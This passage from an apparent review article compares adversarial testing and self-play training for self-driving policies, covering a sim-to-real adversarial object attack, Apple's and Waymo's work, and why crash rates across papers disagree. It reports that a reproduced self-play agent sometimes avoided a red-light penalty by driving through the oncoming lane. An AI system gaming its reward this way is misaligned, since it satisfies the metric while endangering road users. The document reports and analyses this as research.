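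The researchers added two small cars and three fire hydrants to a rendering of a CARLA junction. Over 50 steps, the program adjusted their colours and positions to push a camera-driven car as far as possible from the lane centre. In the rendering, the total deviation reached two to three times that of an undisturbed drive in CARLA. When the researchers put the same objects into CARLA itself, the deviation rose by 46 to 60 percent on the three routes, while random changes raised it by at most 12 percent.

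The physical test used a small radio-controlled car on an indoor track and a flat pattern instead of solid objects. Inserting the pattern into the car's camera images raised the deviation from 48 to 248, while with a random pattern it was 46. The pattern reportedly still disrupted the driving when it was displayed on a monitor in the room.

This study shows that attacks transfer from a simulator to the real world, which answers one objection to the training loop, that failures found in a simulator may exist only there. It doesn't show that training makes a real car safer. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attacked a fixed policy, and they describe their results from retraining it in CARLA as preliminary. Their search changes the objects step by step but has no failure threshold. An agent retrained on the objects' patterns might learn to ignore them and still misjudge an ordinary parked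 lorry.

### Self-play: difficult traffic without an adversary

In self-play, all the cars on a simulated road use the same policy, which learns from all their drives. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

More competent traffic may also cause fewer emergencies. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by giving drivers different priorities. Each driver has random weights for rewards such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying red lights, and it can't see the other drivers' weights. A careful driver may meet one that runs red lights or, occasionally, one that drives against the traffic.

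The Apple researchers simulated 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At their quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. The training discards samples whose outcome was close to what the critic had predicted, which can be up to 80 percent of them. This addresses the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described.

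The finished policy beat the best specialist agents on three public benchmarks without training on the benchmarks' scenarios. In 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions, a rate of 0.4 percent. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

They also report more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in their own simulator, and mention for reference that American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres. That test is also circular, because copies of the same policy, set to prioritise safety, drove all the other vehicles. The benchmarks are better evidence because other software controlled the traffic, but the whole study took place in simulation and left out most of the difficulty of perception.

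Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce this approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using policies a tenth the size and much less simulated driving. On CARLA's standard test routes, their two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the Apple policy. Some failures came from the reward. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to get around the stop line.

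Other habits may work only among copies of the same agent. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. None ended in a collision, but in 59 percent the car on the main road yielded. Hiding the stop lines changed which car yielded in only one case. Two copies can settle on this habit, but a human driver on the side road won't expect it.

Recorded human driving can correct this. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports collision rates below 1.5 percent for agents driving among copies of themselves and among replayed human drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to agents that drive from camera images, whereas earlier policies received the positions of objects directly.

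Self-play trains the agent continually, but it doesn't alter a scenario step by step or search for a failure. It is hard to judge from these results whether agents learn more from self-play than from a dedicated adversary, because the amounts of training differ so much. SEAL's agents trained for a million steps, or about 28 hours of driving, while the Apple policy trained on more than a trillion. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared the Apple policy with agents specialized for particular benchmarks, not with one that had driven equally far against an adversary.

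### What companies have published

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a network that generates camera images and lidar data for simulated drives. The network builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's engineers can change how the simulated car drives, to see what would have happened if it hadn't yielded. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or ask in words for a different time of day, different weather or an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way.

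The second kind of control could supply the scenario parameters for an automatic search. Waymo says such simulations prepare its driving software for rare situations and create a more rigorous safety benchmark. It doesn't describe a program that keeps changing a scene until the software fails, or explain how failures would be used in training.

PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents self-play as the way the company trains its self-driving lorries for rare, dangerous moments. Companies were also involved in older research that came closer to training agents on scenarios made harder until they fail. Seven of the eight researchers who wrote AdvSim (Wang and colleagues) worked at Uber's self-driving unit, and Huawei owns the patent on adversarial sampling described earlier.

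These documents show companies working on parts of the loop, but none of those from Waymo, Uber or Huawei describes the complete loop running on a commercial driving system. Some companies may still use it, since they have little reason to publish how they train their software.

### Why crash rates from different papers don't match

Three of the papers tested their attacks on the simplest target, a car that replays its recorded path and can't react. All three used MetaDrive and Waymo recordings. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crashed.

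| Generator | Stoler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | ADV-0 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| SEAL | 68% | 64% | 59% |
| GOOSE | 41% | 36% | 20% |
| KING | – | 41% | 23% |

The target had no skill that could differ between papers, yet GOOSE's rate in one paper is twice its rate in another. The differences must come from the choice of recordings, the attackers' versions and settings, or each paper's method of counting crashes.

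Comparisons between trained agents have more sources of variation. In unaltered traffic, training with CAT lowered the crash rate relative to training on log replay by 6.5 percentage points in the CAT paper and 6 in the SEAL paper, but by less than 3 in the AlignADV and ADV-0 papers. The learning algorithms and test recordings differed between papers. The researchers also had different stakes in the result, since CAT was their own method in the first paper and a competing method in the other three.

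The rules for ending a run also affect how many crashes are recorded. In SEAL's tests, a run ends when the agent leaves the road, so an agent that drives off early can't crash later.

Comparing SEAL's agents with the Apple policy, which has a collision rate of 0.4 percent, is even less reliable, although both were tested on scenarios from the Waymo data. SEAL's agents drove in recordings selected for interactions between vehicles, among cars that couldn't react, while the Apple policy drove in a much broader set, among cars that could brake for it. Even the recorded human drives have a collision rate of 0.61 percent in that benchmark, according to Sisask and colleagues, so some of the collisions it records must be artefacts.

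The gap between research agents and deployed cars is even larger. SEAL's agent crashed in 15 percent of unaltered runs. Each run lasted about nine seconds, so the agent crashed about once per minute of driving. Li and colleagues cite a figure of one accident per 210,000 kilometres for Waymo, or one every 3,500 hours at 60 kilometres per hour. The difficult recordings and unresponsive traffic exaggerate the difference but can't plausibly explain all of it. A method that prevents a quarter of such an agent's crashes may mostly be fixing faults that deployed cars no longer have.
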